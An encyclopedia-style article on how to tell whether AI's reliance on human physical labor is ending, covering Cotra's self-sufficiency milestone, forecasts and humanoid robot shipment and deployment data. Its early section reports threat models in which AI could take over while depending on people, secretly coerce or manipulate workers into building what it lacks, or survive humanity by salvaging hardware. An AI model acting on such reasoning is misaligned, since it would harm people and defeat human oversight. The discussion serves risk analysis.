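# Indicators that AI's dependence on human physical labor is ending

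## What does AI need human hands for, and what would the end of that need look like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) software runs on equipment that people manufacture, install and repair. A chatbot's answer depends on chips in a data center, the power plants that supply the data center, and the crews who maintain all this equipment. During the 2020s, AI systems have taken on much mental work but far less manual work. The physical-labor bottleneck is the limit that the need for human hands places on what AI systems can build, repair or sustain.

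AI's dependence on human physical labor matters to economists because it limits how fast AI can expand. It matters to AI safety researchers because the people who make AI keep some control over it while it cannot keep itself running. No single statistic measures this dependence, so anyone asking whether it is easing has to combine partial signs, such as robot sales or the number of workers in a mine.

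### The AI production stack

The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI: mines, materials, chip plants, the equipment inside them, power supply, data centers and the transport between them. Globaia, which publishes a map of the materials behind AI, traces one chain from the quartz of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, to silicon ingots and then to wafers, the thin discs that chip plants turn into chips. Other chains start with Ukrainian steel mills, a source of neon gas for chip-printing lasers, and Brazilian sugarcane, the origin of a film inside Nvidia's processors. People operate and repair the machinery at each of these sites, and drivers, crane operators and loaders move the goods between them.

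Chip plants, or fabs, print circuits onto wafers with light. According to a University of Illinois course text, the process can fail at almost any step, and a single stray atom in the original crystal can ruin a chip. The equipment comes from specialized makers in several countries, so a fab also relies on the people elsewhere who build and service its machines. Much of the routine work inside a fab is probably automated already, but people still handle breakdowns, day and night.

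AI also needs electricians and builders to construct data centers and their power supplies, and technicians to replace parts as they fail. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, last about five to seven years according to the research group AI Impacts, so the whole stock needs constant renewal. Parts of the power grid also fail, and their replacements come from other factories with their own workers.

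Many of the remaining jobs are small and scattered. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee named several, such as climbing a pole to replace a fiber-optic cable, threading fiber through a crawl space, carrying a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor, and unloading a self-driving truck. Such jobs are hard to eliminate because they are tied to particular places. Lee pointed out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for one task in a hundred, that person has to be at the mine. Cotra guesses that the stack needs tens of millions of people today.

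AI depends on workers' knowledge as well as their dexterity. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. A robot as dexterous as a person would still lack that knowledge.

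### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026) defined the end of this dependence in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind it, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to direct robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, run the chip-printing machines, and build new data centers and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own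 industry. Cotra considers these abilities clearly beyond today's AI.

She chose the milestone because it bears on human extinction. An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also end itself, since the grid would fail and nobody would make new chips. AI Impacts had made the same argument earlier and answered some objections. One objection is that a very capable AI might work out how to run the stack alone. But unless it had practiced, it would be risking its future on untested skills, and people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice hidden motives. Another is that the AI might coerce or persuade the workers it needed, but it would have to win over a great many of them, spread across the world. A third is that the AI might be indifferent to its own survival. AI Impacts replied that an AI without long-term goals would have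 less reason to seize power in the first place. This reply is weaker than the others because an AI could still kill everyone without planning for what follows, and AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide remains possible.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also argued that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it no longer needed people to support it, because it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he described a RAND project that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team judged that nuclear war and ordinary carbon-dioxide warming would probably leave survivors, but it found two plausible routes to extinction: engineered pathogens, if the AI could also reach communities that isolated themselves, and a few hundred megatons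 of far stronger greenhouse gases. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper on differences of opinion about AI risk, records a more confident version of the argument, in which superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so a collapse caused by AI would destroy the AI and leave some humans alive. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, focuses on freight, arguing that hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization takes a long time, however intelligent the planner is.

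How much machinery a surviving AI would need is less settled than these arguments suggest. Some critics think it could start with one very capable AI on a chip wired to a solar panel, controlling two robots that salvage more chips, panels and robot parts from a world full of abandoned ones. Such a colony could do without the grid and, for some years, without a chip factory. It would need robots deft enough for the salvage work, and it would have to learn to make chips before the salvaged parts wore out, but it would not have to master every stage of production from the start.

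AI's continued dependence on human labor does not prove that it is safe. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Many human rulers have lived off the labor of their subjects and kept power for generations, though revolts brought others down. AI systems could also move toward self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing some people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. Cotra therefore argues for putting safeguards in place before AI is obviously self-sufficient.

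### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and much would change before AI reached it. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines three thresholds that apply to any industry, each based on what would happen to output if the people left.

Suppose a farm grows 100 tonnes of wheat a year. If the people left today, the harvest would drop to zero, even if the farm had plenty of tractors. The farm reaches *adequacy* when its machines can first bring in any harvest without people, even two tonnes. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce the harvest more than losing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when the harvest would rise above 100 tonnes if the people left, because they were hindering the work. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds expense to a chess computer without making it play better.

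Let *Y* be the output of people and AI together, *M* the output of AI and machines without people, and *H* the output of people without AI. Adequacy means *M* > 0, parity means *M* > *H*, and supremacy means *M* > *Y*.

The share of work that machines do is a poor guide to adequacy. Cotra estimates that farms would lose well over 90 percent of their yield without machines, but they would lose all of it without people. Similarly, a mine could cut 99 percent of its workforce and still stop running if its last electrician left. Labor per tonne can therefore fall for decades while *M* stays at zero.

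For the AI production stack, the parity test is informative only if it removes the AI and leaves the ordinary machinery in place. Nobody can etch a modern chip by hand, so removing every machine would set *H* to zero, and the stack would pass parity as soon as it passed adequacy.

Bare adequacy might also fall short of self-sufficiency. If chips last five to seven years, roughly 14 to 20 percent of the stock wears out each year. A stack that replaced chips more slowly than that would shrink, and so would the number of AI systems available to run it. Supremacy is the other extreme. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it comes well after AI becomes barely self-sufficient, and that by then people would be worse than useless at any physical goal with a checkable outcome, from mining ore to launching a rocket.

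Adequacy, the point at which machines can only just do the work without people, will be hard to recognize. Cotra observed that nobody would bother to hand AI research to machines that could only just do it. This should be even more true of a chip plant, where a failed trial would be very expensive. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots are everywhere in the stack, people still do occasional tasks, and no one can tell how replaceable those people are.

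### How far away it is

In the *Asterisk* debate, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks that humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are of little use now mainly because of their software, and that the software will improve quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also a problem. The human hand has a dense sense of touch that no robot matches, and a human body works for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is worthless to a business. He estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to go from the first prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion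 affordable, repairable machines.

They also differ on how many robots the job takes. Cotra spoke of millions of bodies, and used ten thousand humanoids a year as a rough figure for current production. If output doubled every year, it would pass one million a year in just under seven years and 100 million a year in a little over thirteen. Even at that rate, which Lee would regard as fast, only the lower requirement would be met within her ten years.

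Lee's main evidence is the precedent of Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on sidewalks. Six years before the debate, he reported on the company and concluded that its robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, although as far as Lee can tell they needed no technical breakthrough. He suspects that repair costs and thin margins have held them back. The precedent is a fair warning about physical products in general, but it applies less well to chip-making, where demand already exceeds supply and, as Cotra argued, anyone who could staff a new fab with robots would have a strong reason to do it. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable but doubted that routine labor was the obstacle.

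Cotra replied that AI will acquire unwritten knowledge because companies will find it profitable to train AI on fab workers' tasks, and because more intelligent systems will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Her forecast depends heavily on these two predictions, which are about AI that does not yet exist. Lee did agree that AI could reach a weaker milestone a decade or more sooner, making all the decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions.

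A later forecast falls between the two, nearer to Cotra's. In November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is close to self-sufficiency but not identical to it. Erdil expects robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed as early as 2027.

### Capability, deployment and the choice of measures

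Cotra's definition depends on both what robots can do and what companies have deployed them to do. AI might be able to run every power plant in the stack while people still ran them. If those people then died, the AI would have to build and place its robots in a hurry, and it might fail. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from the same distinction, noting that even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, they would still be physical objects that can't be copied like software. Cotra expects deployment inside the AI industry to trail capability by no more than a couple of years, because the industry adopts new tools quickly and is lightly regulated. Lee, with taxis and sidewalk robots in mind, expects a much longer delay.

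Because of this delay, some measures give earlier warning than others. Leading indicators move before the change of interest, and lagging indicators move only after it. For the end of human labor in the stack, a better robot hand or a jump in factory orders for robots is a leading indicator, while hours worked per tonne of ore is a lagging one. Leading indicators produce false alarms, as the lunch robots did for Lee. Lagging indicators are less prone to them, but by the time they move, companies have already installed the machines. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on what it is used to measure. Robots at work in fabs are a lagging indicator of what robots can do but a leading indicator of self-sufficiency. Cotra and Lee disagree over how much weight humanoids deserve compared with automation of any kind.

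The available measures fall into four groups. The first tracks how many robots factories make, what an hour of robot work costs, and whether customers pay for that work. The second tracks human involvement behind the machines, such as remote operators who steer a robot or advise a driverless truck. The third counts human hours, either within one industry or along its whole supply chain, and tracks which tasks in fabs and on the grid are done with nobody present. The fourth measures closure, the share of its own inputs that a production system makes for itself, including its robots.

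## How many robots are being made, and how fast is output growing?

Robot makers shipped roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,000 to 40,000. Output is an early indicator because companies have to build robots before they can replace workers with them. It is also easy to misread, because shipment figures include robots whether or not they do any work.

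### Output by type of robot

In a report published by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each of five types factories made in 2025. They also calculated how long output of each type takes to double, based on the trend since 2022. The last column below converts each doubling time into yearly growth.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth |
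|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years | 9% |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years | 22% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years | 29% |

If output rises by a factor *F* over *t* months, the doubling time is *t* × ln 2 / ln *F*. News reports usually give a percentage increase, which must first be converted to a factor. A 300 percent increase makes output four times its old level, so *F* is 4. If that takes twelve months, output doubles every six months. Misreading "up 300 percent" as "tripled" gives a doubling time of about seven and a half months instead.

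The largest categories of robots matter least to the AI production stack. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms do far more factory work, especially in electronics and car plants, but they are a mature product that manufacturers were already making in large numbers in the 1990s. Their growth can still pick up, as it did in the 2010s when China's industrial expansion ended a long plateau.

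Denain and Rivière consider the quadruped trend more reliable than the humanoid one because it starts from a larger base and customers buy the machines for inspection, security and surveillance. But the quadruped count is uncertain too. In *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030*, the market-research firm Smart Analytics Global put combined shipments of humanoids and quadrupeds at nearly 53,000 in 2025, while Epoch's two estimates add up to 97,000.

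### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counts the industrial robots that weld, lift and assemble in factories. In September, IFR (2026) reported that factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The number in operation grew 9 percent to 5 million. At those rates, annual installations would double in a little under seven years and the number in operation in eight, which is close to Epoch's figure for arms.

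The 11 percent increase in 2025 was partly a recovery. According to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025), installations in 2024 were 2 percent below the 2022 record. Installations in 2025 were therefore only about 9 percent above that record.

According to the IFR figures, factories installed 600,000 robots in the year, but the working stock grew by only about 400,000. About 200,000 of the new robots, a third of the total, must therefore have replaced ones that were worn out or discarded. As a stock ages, a larger share of output goes to replacement, so production can keep rising while the number of working robots levels off.

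The IFR counts professional service robots separately. Makers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, including 117,000 that move goods around warehouses and other sites. Total shipments rose 24 percent, a rate that doubles them in a little over three years. They are nearly half as large as industrial robot shipments and are growing much faster.

### Five counts of the same half-year

No organization keeps a standard count of humanoid robots, and at least five totals are circulating for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 worldwide, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A third market-research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's (2026) *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.

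Two Chinese groups published much higher numbers. The China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance put shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robot shipments surge in China* (2026). The Committee of 100, an industry committee, put them at over 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

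| Counted by | Total, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers) | – | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (Chinese makers) | – | – | – |

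AgiBot in Shanghai and Unitree in Hangzhou are the two largest makers. Of the three research firms, IDC has the lowest figure for Unitree but the highest total, because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms do.

The counts for 2025 show the same pattern. The alliance, in figures published by CNMRA, counted about 20,000 humanoids from Chinese makers, while the consultancy Omdia estimated about 13,000 worldwide. Both put AgiBot at just over 5,000. But the alliance credits a smaller company, Leju, with over 2,000, while Omdia puts it between 150 and 500, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). The alliance may have included small classroom models or accepted a generous figure from the company.

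Definitions explain part of the gap, including whether a robot with a human-like upper body on a wheeled base counts as a humanoid. Unitree (2026) excludes such robots from its totals and has advised against adding different types together. Counterpoint Research apparently counts at least some of them, since its third-ranked maker, Galbot, launched a two-armed robot on wheels in January. But if Counterpoint's 22,000 already includes wheeled robots, counting them can't explain much of the difference between 22,000 and 40,000.

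Size probably affects the count more. IDC credited AgiBot with 5,200 humanoids in 2025, but only about 1,300 were full-size, according to CGTN's *IDC report* (2026). The Shenzhen company UBTECH uses a much narrower category for its own sales, limited to robots over 160 centimeters tall that are neither remote-controlled nor toys. Other companies have begun to sell small, cheap humanoids online for children's education and companionship, according to IT Home's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Counting every such product could easily add thousands to the total.

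Counting at different stages of a sale makes less difference, at least for Unitree. Its listing prospectus shows 5,716 humanoids built in 2025, 5,511 shipped and 5,215 booked as sales, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). The highest figure is only 10 percent above the lowest. Unitree had earlier put its 2025 output at over 6,500, which is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. Counting orders would give a higher figure, but Unitree has said only that they exceeded deliveries.

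Shipment counts can also miss robots that a maker puts to work in its own plants. Counterpoint, which counted installations for 2025, gave Tesla nearly 5 percent of the world total, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). That is close to 800 robots, while Omdia put Tesla's shipments at 500 at most. Such omissions could become serious if AI companies start building robots for their own data centers.

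The makers' announcements allow a rough check on the highest count. AgiBot's cumulative output reached 15,000 in June, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Subtracting the 5,200 it shipped in 2025 leaves at most 9,800 for the first half of 2026. Unitree's cumulative output reached about 18,000 by August 12, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), so it built at most 12,300 between the start of the year and that date. Even if Unitree had shipped all of those by the end of June, other Chinese makers would have needed to ship about 18,000 in six months to bring the total to 40,000, but Counterpoint credits all other makers worldwide with about 5,300.

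The 40,000 figure is therefore probably based on a much looser definition, or on something other than deliveries. Liao notes that the committee did not disclose its method. The research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is better supported and roughly agrees with company filings where they exist. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the half-year, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026), and Counterpoint's market share for the company implies about 970. The IFR may provide a more standard count, as it now runs an annual survey of humanoids alongside its other two (IFR, 2026).

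### How long can output keep doubling every six months?

The research firms agree more closely on growth than on totals. Output in the first half of 2026 was 3.7 times the level of a year earlier by Smart Analytics Global's count, nearly 4 times by Counterpoint's and 5.3 times by IDC's. These increases correspond to doubling times of 6.3, 6 and 5 months, respectively. A firm that leaves out the same kinds of robots every year can still get the growth rate about right, even if its total is too low.

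Growth estimates are unreliable when they mix counts made by different methods. A separate report in March put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400. Comparing that number with the committee's 40,000 for half a year would give a doubling time of under four months, but most of that apparent growth could come from the change in method.

Growth rates are also misleading when the starting number is tiny. UBTECH's sales of full-size humanoids rose 35,866 percent in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Sales went from three robots to 1,079, equivalent to doubling about every six weeks. At that pace, UBTECH would have sold nearly 390,000 in 2026, but it sold 921 in the first half of the year.

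The same caution applies to the whole industry. IDC's figures imply that humanoid shipments rose from roughly 3,000 to 18,000 in 2025, an increase of about 15,000. Industrial robot installations grew by only 11 percent, but that was an increase of about 60,000.

Denain and Rivière extended their trends to 2031 and got a world with about 75 million humanoids. Twelve doublings in six years multiply 16,000 by 4,096, which gives 66 million built in 2031 alone. (The 75 million may be a total of all humanoids ever built, since their matching figure for wheeled robots, 593 million, is far too high for one year's output at the growth rate they give.)

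They call this projection much more speculative than the others, partly because the base is small, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, which is a poor guide to how many a factory or warehouse would buy. They still count the trend as some evidence, because humanoid output has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines. In a later scenario, they assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches roughly 200,000 a year.

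The latest figures suggest that growth may have begun to slow. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). For shipments to keep doubling every six months, makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the second half, including about 28,000 in the fourth quarter. If they only match the third quarter, shipments will have grown 45 percent from the first half to the second, a doubling time of about eleven months.

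AgiBot's quarterly output has hardly grown during the year. Its cumulative total rose from 15,000 robots in June to 20,000 in September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about 5,000 in a quarter, the same rate as its shipments in the first half. Nearly all of the industry's third-quarter growth must have come from other makers. However, one quarter is weak evidence, and robot sales may well be seasonal.

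Market forecasters expect slower growth than the recent trend, but they keep raising their numbers. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and by September IDC had raised this to over 750,000. The newer forecast implies that output will double about every eleven months from 2025. Smart Analytics Global expects 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which means doubling every sixteen months. Morgan Stanley began the year expecting 14,000 shipments in China in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000, and to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

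Faster output also affects Cotra and Lee's disagreement over how soon there could be enough robot bodies. Counterpoint's count suggests at least 50,000 humanoids for 2026, five times the rough figure Cotra used. If output doubled every year from there, it would pass a million a year in a little over four years, instead of almost seven from Cotra's figure. It would reach the higher requirement, 100 million a year, in about eleven years, still just outside Cotra's ten.

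### China's share

Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids. In the first half of 2026, they accounted for 95 percent of shipments by IDC's count and over 97 percent by Smart Analytics Global's. Customers in China bought about 78 percent, and news reports sometimes confuse this share with the first. For example, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents IDC's figure for robots bought in China as the share that China shipped.

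China's lead in industrial robots is smaller but still large. Its factories installed 295,000 in 2024, 54 percent of the world total, and Chinese makers outsold foreign ones at home for the first time, according to Evertiq. *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that American factories installed 38,000 in 2025. The IFR estimates that China installed about ten times as many that year, which would bring its share above 60 percent. In 2025 China also exported more industrial robots than it imported for the first time, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

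The Chinese company Unitree plans to spend two years building a plant that could make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year. Such plans are an early but rough indicator of output. UBTECH, for example, ended 2025 with capacity for more than 6,000 humanoids a year but sold 1,079 that year.

Robot production is so concentrated in China that a surge in output would probably show up first in Chinese data. Outsiders depend on what Chinese companies and industry groups choose to publish. Unitree and UBTECH are listed on stock exchanges and have to report their results to investors, so their filings are more reliable for tracking output than the industry groups' totals.

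### From robots built to hours of work

Makers shipped about 54,000 humanoid robots between the start of 2025 and September 2026, according to Counterpoint. That is about 1 percent of the number of industrial robots in use. It is also roughly the most humanoids that could be in use now, since few existed before 2025 and some of the newer ones have presumably broken down or gone into storage. Nobody appears to publish a count of those still in use.

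The amount of human labor that robots replace depends not only on their number but also on how many hours each one works, how fast it works compared with a person, and how many hours people spend operating and supervising it. For example, 50,000 humanoids that each worked 4,000 hours a year at half human speed, with no human help, would replace 100 million hours of labor a year, or about 50,000 full-time workers. If only one in ten did useful work and the rest were in stage shows or laboratories, they would replace about 5,000. For comparison, Cotra guesses that the AI production stack needs tens of millions of people.

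The IFR's measure of robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, has a similar weakness. It rises when a company buys robots or cuts staff. The world average is 152, and South Korea leads with 1,066, or about one robot for every nine employees. Density does not measure what those employees do or whether the factories could run without them.

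## Are general-purpose robots doing paid work or giving demonstrations?

Most humanoids sold so far perform for audiences, help with research and teaching, or collect data for training other robots. Perhaps 4,000 of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to factories and warehouses. A handful of those sites have released figures on hours and output, which show a very small amount of steady work.

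### Six kinds of evidence

Robot makers use the word "deployment" for anything from practice runs to regular work shifts. The table ranks the evidence they offer from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged video | The robot made these movements at least once | How many takes it needed, and whether someone sped up the film or steered the robot |
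| Live demonstration | The robot can do the task on demand, at the speed the audience sees | Whether it works outside a prepared setting |
| Unpaid pilot | It can do the task at a customer's site, with the customer's own parts | Whether the work is worth any money |
| Paid pilot | A customer will pay for a trial | Whether the customer is buying labor, or experience and publicity |
| Repeat order | A customer who has seen the results wants more robots | How many hours the robots work |
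| Continuous shifts with published output | The robot can keep up a known pace with a known failure rate | How much people help, and what the work costs |

Deployments do not always go through these steps in order. For example, a robot maker can publish its output from one good week before any customer has placed a second order.

Knowing which step a robot has reached matters because its maker may describe it as much further along. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, founder of the American robot maker Figure, claimed that a "fleet" of its humanoids was already at work in BMW's South Carolina car plant. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, a Figure robot had operated there only in off-hours, practicing picking up and placing parts.

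### Where the humanoids go

Counterpoint Research sorted the 22,000 humanoids it counted in the first half of 2026 by use. More than 60 percent were for entertainment, research and data collection, about 19 percent for guiding visitors and serving customers, 13 percent for manufacturing, and 5 percent for warehousing and logistics. That works out to about 2,900 robots for manufacturing and 1,100 for warehousing and logistics, or 4,000 in all. By comparison, factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in half a year.

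The figure of 4,000 probably overstates how many robots do regular work, since it includes some in trials. Among the other uses, a humanoid that dances at a shopping mall earns rental income, but the customer is paying for a demonstration. Robots that collect data do no useful labor now, but their data may help later models do some. Unstaffed pharmacies are a service use, and Counterpoint describes them as training grounds too.

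Smart Analytics Global put "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70 percent of shipments in the same half-year, up from about 50 percent a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics categories total only 37 percent. Smart Analytics Global may be counting robots that collect data or are rented for performances as commercial. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for tracking physical labor because they separate robots in a car plant from robots in a showroom.

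IDC supports the lower figure, having found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025. That leaves at most 15 percent of that year's roughly 18,000 humanoids, or 2,700, for factories and warehouses. By Counterpoint's figures, more than that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 alone, mainly because total shipments grew.

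### What robots can do on their own

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for Epoch AI, rates robots on 14 tasks. It considers the best robot of any shape, but counts only machines that act without human control. This excludes most factory robots, because they repeat programmed movements or have a human operator.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
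| Pilot | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

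Three of the four tasks in the top two rows are mostly navigation. Navigation is easier than grasping because a robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. Wheeled robots, drones, submersibles and fixed arms do the work in all four tasks, and none of the tasks depends on humanoids.

Plugging in cables inside a computer case is the closest of the 14 tasks to a data-center technician's job. One research robot inserted four types of rigid plug without failing, taking 27 seconds for each. Loose cables in a cramped case are harder to plug in, and no robot had attempted the full task.

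Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to be transfer, the ability to handle objects, places or tasks that were not part of a robot's training. In most demonstrations, engineers have tuned the robot to one task in one setting. For example, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door and a lockbox with a key, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. The reviewers took this as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks.

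A robot that can't transfer its skills to new situations can still earn money if its work never varies. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent passed inspection. Companies can also arrange warehouses and some factories around a robot. They can't do this with construction sites, which change every day, or with the sites of many of the scattered jobs that Cotra and Lee listed, such as climbing a pole to replace a cable. These jobs are a large part of the physical-labor bottleneck, so evidence of transfer would be a stronger sign that the bottleneck is ending than another thousand robots on tablet production lines.

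Researchers disagree about how hard it will be for robots to transfer skills from one task to another. In *Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026), the robot maker Evan Beard says a robot trained to fold shirts can do so on a different table in different light, but fails if asked to hang up a jacket. Beard doubts that more computing power or better algorithms will fix this, and expects each new kind of job to need its own training examples. Beard's company, Standard Bots, sells robots based on that approach, so Beard has a commercial interest in this view.

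Some evidence counts against Beard's view. Physical Intelligence's software has folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. It also tidied bedrooms in new homes after training in about 104 others, although it often failed on the first try. Rivière and Denain found this kind of transfer in only two household tasks, laundry and tidying.

Robots are learning individual skills faster than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges admits he badly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots beat the test within months without one. However, they learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. This is good evidence that robots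 can learn almost any single skill, but weaker evidence that they can learn without human demonstrations.

Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this matters less than transfer, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at those speeds, a robot working 20 hours would do only about two to seven hours' worth of human work, which is less than a person does in an eight-hour shift.

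### Figure at BMW

After off-hours practice, Figure AI's Figure 02 robot moved to a working production line. It took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. The company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded.

Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts means 30,000 cycles, or about one per car. The contribution to the 30,000 cars was therefore loading about three metal parts for each.

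The robot averaged 150 seconds per cycle, calculated by dividing its running hours by its cycles, while BMW's line required 84. Either the robot was too slow or its running time included waits for the line. In its account, Figure gives targets of over 99 percent correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but not how often the robot met them. The forearm failed more often than any other part.

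The pilot used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). They worked ten-hour shifts, five days a week. At that rate, one robot would reach the pilot's total of 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, about the six months of daily running that Figure describes, so probably only one robot was on the line at a time. The total is less than two-thirds of the hours one full-time worker works in a year.

BMW Group (2026) calls this work a completed pilot. In June it announced that a newer model, Figure 03, would start a different job at the plant, sorting mixed parts into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes this as a "first demonstration" and reports no output data. BMW's willingness to continue is a good sign for Figure, but the new job starts again at an early step on the scale, and BMW has not announced a larger fleet for the job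 Figure 02 learned.

### Agility's warehouse robots

Digit, a humanoid robot made by another American company, Agility Robotics, has logged over 65,000 working hours across nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That is 52 times Figure's total at BMW, and equal to about 32 years of full-time work by one person.

Digit's best-documented job is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. It had moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) there by November 2025, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). The announcement gives no speed or failure rate. A person working full time and moving one tote a minute would need about ten months to match that total. Digit also loads machines and sorts goods for other customers, including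 the parts maker Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian factories, according to The Robot Report. For now, Digit works in a sectioned-off area, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility’s Humanoid Deployment Process*.

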